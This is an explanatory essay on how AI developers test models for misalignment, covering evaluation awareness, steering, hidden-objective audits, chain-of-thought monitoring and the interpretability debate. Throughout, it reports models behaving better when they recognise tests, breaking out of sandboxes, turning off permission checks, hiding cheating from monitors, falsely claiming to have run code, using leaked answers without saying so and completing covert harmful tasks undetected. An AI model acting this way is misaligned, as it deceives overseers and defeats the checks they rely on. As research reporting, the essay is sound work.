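New versions also arrive faster than anyone could run a trial like the Swedish one for mammograms. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. It focused on how much the model could speed up AI research and did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. Anthropic argues that each model is safe by describing what has changed since the last one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepts that frequent releases make this necessary, but worries that an argument could stay in use after its evidence no longer applies, if each change looks too minor to matter.

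### What a clean test record is worth

Unlike an eye-screening program, a language model can sometimes tell a test from real use, because its training text includes discussions of AI safety tests and because invented scenarios often look invented. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term means that something in the model's text or internal calculations distinguishes the two situations, and it doesn't imply consciousness.

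Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as real, and never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of 300 tests, it has only a 5% chance of getting through all of them without misbehaving, so a clean record is good evidence against the flaw. If it recognises 270 of them, only 30 can reveal anything, and the chance rises to 74%. In general, a model that misbehaves at rate p and recognises a share r of n tests passes them all with probability

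(1 − p)^((1 − r)n)

As r approaches 1, this probability approaches 1 however large p is. A sound model also passes, so the clean record no longer distinguishes the two. Running more tests helps if testers know that r is well below 1, but they usually have only a rough idea of r.

Models are also likely to recognise some kinds of test more often than others. A staged plot in which the model could blackmail an executive is easier to recognise as a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet. Tests for the most dangerous behaviour may therefore be the least informative.

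Watching a model in real use avoids this problem because there is no test to recognise. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude, and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety controls or started helper programs with their permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model apparently did it to finish the user's task rather than for any purpose of its own. The low rate is reassuring, but 0.01% of 100 million outputs would be 10,000, and the count includes only what the monitoring caught.

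A model could also escape detection by misbehaving too rarely for a test to catch. To see whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, Anthropic told it to perform a harmless action 1% of the time, such as using a particular variable name in code. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never performed the action in 4,000 attempts. It succeeded only when the researchers supplied random characters or a working procedure. Current Claude models therefore seem unable to use this strategy without help.

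### How often models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it.

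System cards report how often models mention unprompted that they are being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested, or refused to answer because of it, in about 13% of cases, much more often than earlier models. In October 2025, about two weeks after releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 chances to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had said it was in a test too often for the results to be a reliable guide to its real behaviour.

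Counting such comments misses cases where the model recognizes that it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Anthropic now looks for these cases with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in words what the numbers inside the model represent at one point in a text. In one test, Mythos 5.1 behaved well over many simulated months of talking to a user who had become very dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, yet at several points the tool described the conversation as an exercise that somebody was scoring.

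These descriptions are post-hoc explanations, so they may be wrong. Anthropic applied the tool mostly to an early version of Mythos 5.1 and to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the findings don't show how common the behaviour is.

For newer cards, Anthropic has turned the method into a rate. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model appears to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results:

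| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2. The figures don't show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting this. The omission matters because Anthropic's other results are improving. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any so far on the same audit, and the model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

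In one case, a rough calculation suggests that increased recognition of tests explains only a small part of the improvement in the models' behaviour. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and gave them over 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the tasks and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Suppose the models never break out when they recognise a test, and recognise these tests as often as the table suggests. The rise in recognition from 35% to 43% would then have lowered the rate only from 21% to about 18%. Recognition could explain the rest of the fall only if it was much more common in the sandbox than in the audit.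 That is possible, since a task that can't be done without breaking out may look like a test.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

Researchers can test whether recognition affects behaviour by interfering with it. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers collect these vectors while the model reads texts that look like tests, do the same for texts that look like real use, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, v, is a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test". They then run the test again and replace each vector h with

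h′ = h − αv

where α sets how strongly they push. This is called steering. If the model behaves worse with the steering, its good behaviour in the test probably depended in part on recognising it.

Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) checked that steering works in a case where they knew the answer. They trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its computer code in tests but not in real use. Steering made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had calculated the steering direction from the model before this training. This is encouraging because it means the method did not need a clean example of the hidden behaviour, which nobody has in a real case. But leaving out type hints is a simple habit. In a complicated moral situation, recognising that it is being tested may affect a model's behaviour in more ways than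 one direction can capture.

Recognising tests has had a real but limited effect on Claude's behaviour. Transformer reports that Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, and that the model then misbehaved more in some tests. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent, rather than prompting it to fool anyone. That is plausible, but the model may still behave worse when nothing reminds it of those principles.

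thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar result for that model. With recognition suppressed, it cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic offered two readings of this. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggested. Or suspecting a test might be one of the ways it notices that a request is fishy, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Repeating the tests with requests that real people had used for harm might help to separate the two. thezvi adds that steering had much less effect on recognition the model didn't voice, so the experiment may have understated the effect of removing recognition completely.

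Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 and found a slightly larger increase in deception and important omissions, but still called the overall effect modest. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal state could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had also been modest so far.

Other developers have found the same kind of effect. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to follow written rules against deception, and the rate at which it secretly broke its instructions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited its written reasoning to say that the situation was real, it broke the rules more often.

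Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the internal readings suggested that the model thought its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action that someone had apparently left open to it. If it made the same mistake in a real company's network, it could do real damage. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than behaviour in tests.

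### Searching a model for a hidden objective

If tests can't rule out a bad motive, investigators could look for one directly. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a version of Claude that they had given a hidden objective.

The researchers based the objective on a known weakness in how developers train assistants. Developers often reward an assistant for answers that a second network, called a reward model, scores highly. The score is a proxy objective, and it is sometimes high for the wrong reasons. The researchers invented 52 such errors, for example that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Claude on fictional documents that described these errors as fact, and then on conversations that exploited most of them. Claude began to exploit the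 others too, although it had only read about them. It had apparently learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to find it. Three could search the training data and examine the model's internal state, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed.

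The successful teams combined several methods. One was the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. Features active during odd answers led the teams to the documents about reward models. Another method was to make the model write the user's side of a conversation, which could reveal the objective because the concealment training had covered only the assistant's side. Teams could also notice something strange, such as chocolate where it didn't belong, and search the training data for it.

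The result is less encouraging than it sounds because it depended heavily on the training data. Searching that data for "chocolate" turns up documents that practically state the objective, and a real model that picked up a bad motive by accident would probably not have learned it from anything so explicit. The comparison between teams is also weak, because only one team lacked access and it may have been unlucky. All four teams knew there was something to find, while a company testing a new product wouldn't know that.

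Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents built from Claude, without the training data. An agent working alone identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. So the data were not essential, but investigators without them usually failed. Another group rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, so that outside researchers could try their own methods.

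*AuditBench*, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), is a much broader test, with 56 models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing the regulation of AI, and not to confess to it. The researchers compared how well an AI investigator did with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internal state sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that sent the model a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator, for instance because it couldn't interpret their output. Hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from examples. The model in the first experiment had learned a good deal from documents, so it may have been an easy case.

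### The reasons a model writes down

The easiest explanation to get from a language model is the one it writes itself. Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A user can read it without special tools, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

A language model can give a correct answer and then wrongly describe how it reached it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is valid but is not the method it had used.

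In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that appeared to contain the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. They also trained models on tasks where a loophole earned a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six kinds of task, the models mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

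These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn all of a model's reasons from its written reasoning. But a model doesn't need to write anything down to copy an answer from a hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguished reasoning that merely rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. When they made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through several steps to use them, the steps generally appeared in the text. Models could learn to disguise these steps, but only with considerable help.

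Written reasoning is therefore most useful when the task is hard and nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

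Tests of Mythos 5.1, one of the newest Claude models, give mixed evidence on whether reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch harmful behavior. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic told the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and 16 to 17% when it could, so reading the reasoning prevented about a third of the successes. But Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning and did just as well when it wrote none, which limits how much a monitor can learn from reading it. In a similar test on real Linux computers, the model went unnoticed 22% of the time with its extended reasoning turned off and 13% with it on.

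Anthropic also asked Mythos 5.1 to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as not mentioning a certain word. The model did this better than every earlier Claude model except Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. That seems fair, because the ability to leave something out on request doesn't show that a model does so unprompted.

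The summary a model writes at the end of a task needs checking too. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had not run either. The internal readings indicated that the claim was invented, but the session's lack of a tool for running code was enough to show this. In another test, Anthropic left the solution to a programming task in the model's files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. A log of the files the model opened would show where the answer came from more reliably than anything the model wrote about it.

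### The dispute over looking inside

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for explaining these models from the inside in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that a company can't rule out deception or a desire for power in its model by watching how it behaves, because a deceptive model would hide the evidence. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal such tendencies in a finished model, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He thought extremely powerful AI might arrive around the same time, so researchers were racing to understand models before then. He supported limiting exports of advanced chips to China to give them more time, and requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He also mentioned decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, such as mortgage assessments.

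Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He agrees that behaviour alone isn't enough. But current interpretability tools also miss things, and researchers can't tell how much. A sparse autoencoder, for example, never reproduces a model's internal numbers exactly, and something important could be in the part it leaves out. Finding a feature that stands for deceiving the user is informative, but the model may still be deceptive if researchers don't find one. Nanda therefore wants interpretability to be one layer of evidence among several.

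An imperfect internal examination can still add a lot to behavioural tests. Suppose the tests catch half of all deceptive models and the examination catches 60%. If the two fail independently, only 20% of deceptive models get past both. An examination that catches only models the tests already catch adds nothing. Internal tools are likely to miss different cases from behavioural tests, since a model that recognises a test and behaves well in it may still represent it internally as a test. But nobody has measured how independent the failures are in models that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

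Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that researchers shouldn't expect to explain a large network as a mechanism made of understandable parts. A model may take up terabytes, and a person can read perhaps a few pages, so any account short enough to follow has to leave nearly everything out, just as meteorologists don't explain storms molecule by molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to years of disappointing results. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how a 70-billion-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions, and their account failed to hold when they changed the format slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns across the whole network that correspond to something like honesty and then measuring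 or changing them.

The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation but weaker against the search for one particular fault, because a page is enough to report that a model thinks it is in a test. An investigator who finds a hidden motive needs to understand only the part of the network involved, but certifying that there is none would require accounting for the whole network. Amodei's goal is closer to certification, so the objection applies to it.

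By late 2026, none of the three positions had clearly won. Anthropic uses interpretability more than ever, but alongside other evidence. Help Net Security reports that for the 5.2 models, Anthropic also relied on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and outside testers. This practice is very close to what Nanda recommended. No published result comes close to showing that most problems can be detected reliably. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei himself describes interpretability as one defence among several, along with better training, monitoring and legislation.

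In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards the more modest goal of finding methods that it could show were useful for a practical problem. The success of plain prompting in *AuditBench* supports this shift, since it shows that a more detailed view of a model's insides doesn't automatically help an investigator.

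Hendrycks and Hiscott can cite steering in their favour, since it treats recognition of a test as a single direction across many numbers and needs no account of its mechanism. It is the only method here that has estimated how much recognition affects behaviour. But researchers also used sparse autoencoder features, the kind of part-by-part explanation Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, to help find the hidden objective and to suppress recognition in Sonnet 4.5. The most useful next result might be one that all three sides would accept, such as the steering experiment on Fable 5.2 with its effects published.

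### Narrow tasks with complete checks

Much of this difficulty disappears when people use the same model for a task whose output they can check completely. If a programmer asks a model to sort a list of a million names, a short program can confirm that the result is in alphabetical order and contains exactly the original names. The programmer doesn't need to know how the model sorted them. If the program checks every list, it also doesn't matter whether the model can detect a test. The same goes for a formal proof. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

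Most software has a less complete specification. One customer used Opus 5.5 to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken engineers weeks. A conversion like this is fairly easy to check, because engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and see whether the outputs match. They can't test every possible input, though, so the programs may still differ on a rare one.

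People also omit requirements that seem too obvious to write down. When Anthropic asked Opus 5 to make a web app's pages load faster, the model also changed how the app behaved. The result would have passed a test that measured only loading time. The remedy was to also test that the app's behaviour was unchanged, which is much easier than explaining why the model changed it.

Even a perfect test of the program doesn't cover everything the model does while writing it. In the Linux test, Mythos 5.1 had orders to do a harmful task, such as copying out a password or weakening a firewall, alongside legitimate work. With reasoning turned off and a strict limit on what it could write, it completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts. A model could do this and still deliver code that passes every test. A company can limit the damage by giving the model no passwords and no connection to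 the outside world, but people have to give the model more access to get more useful work from it.
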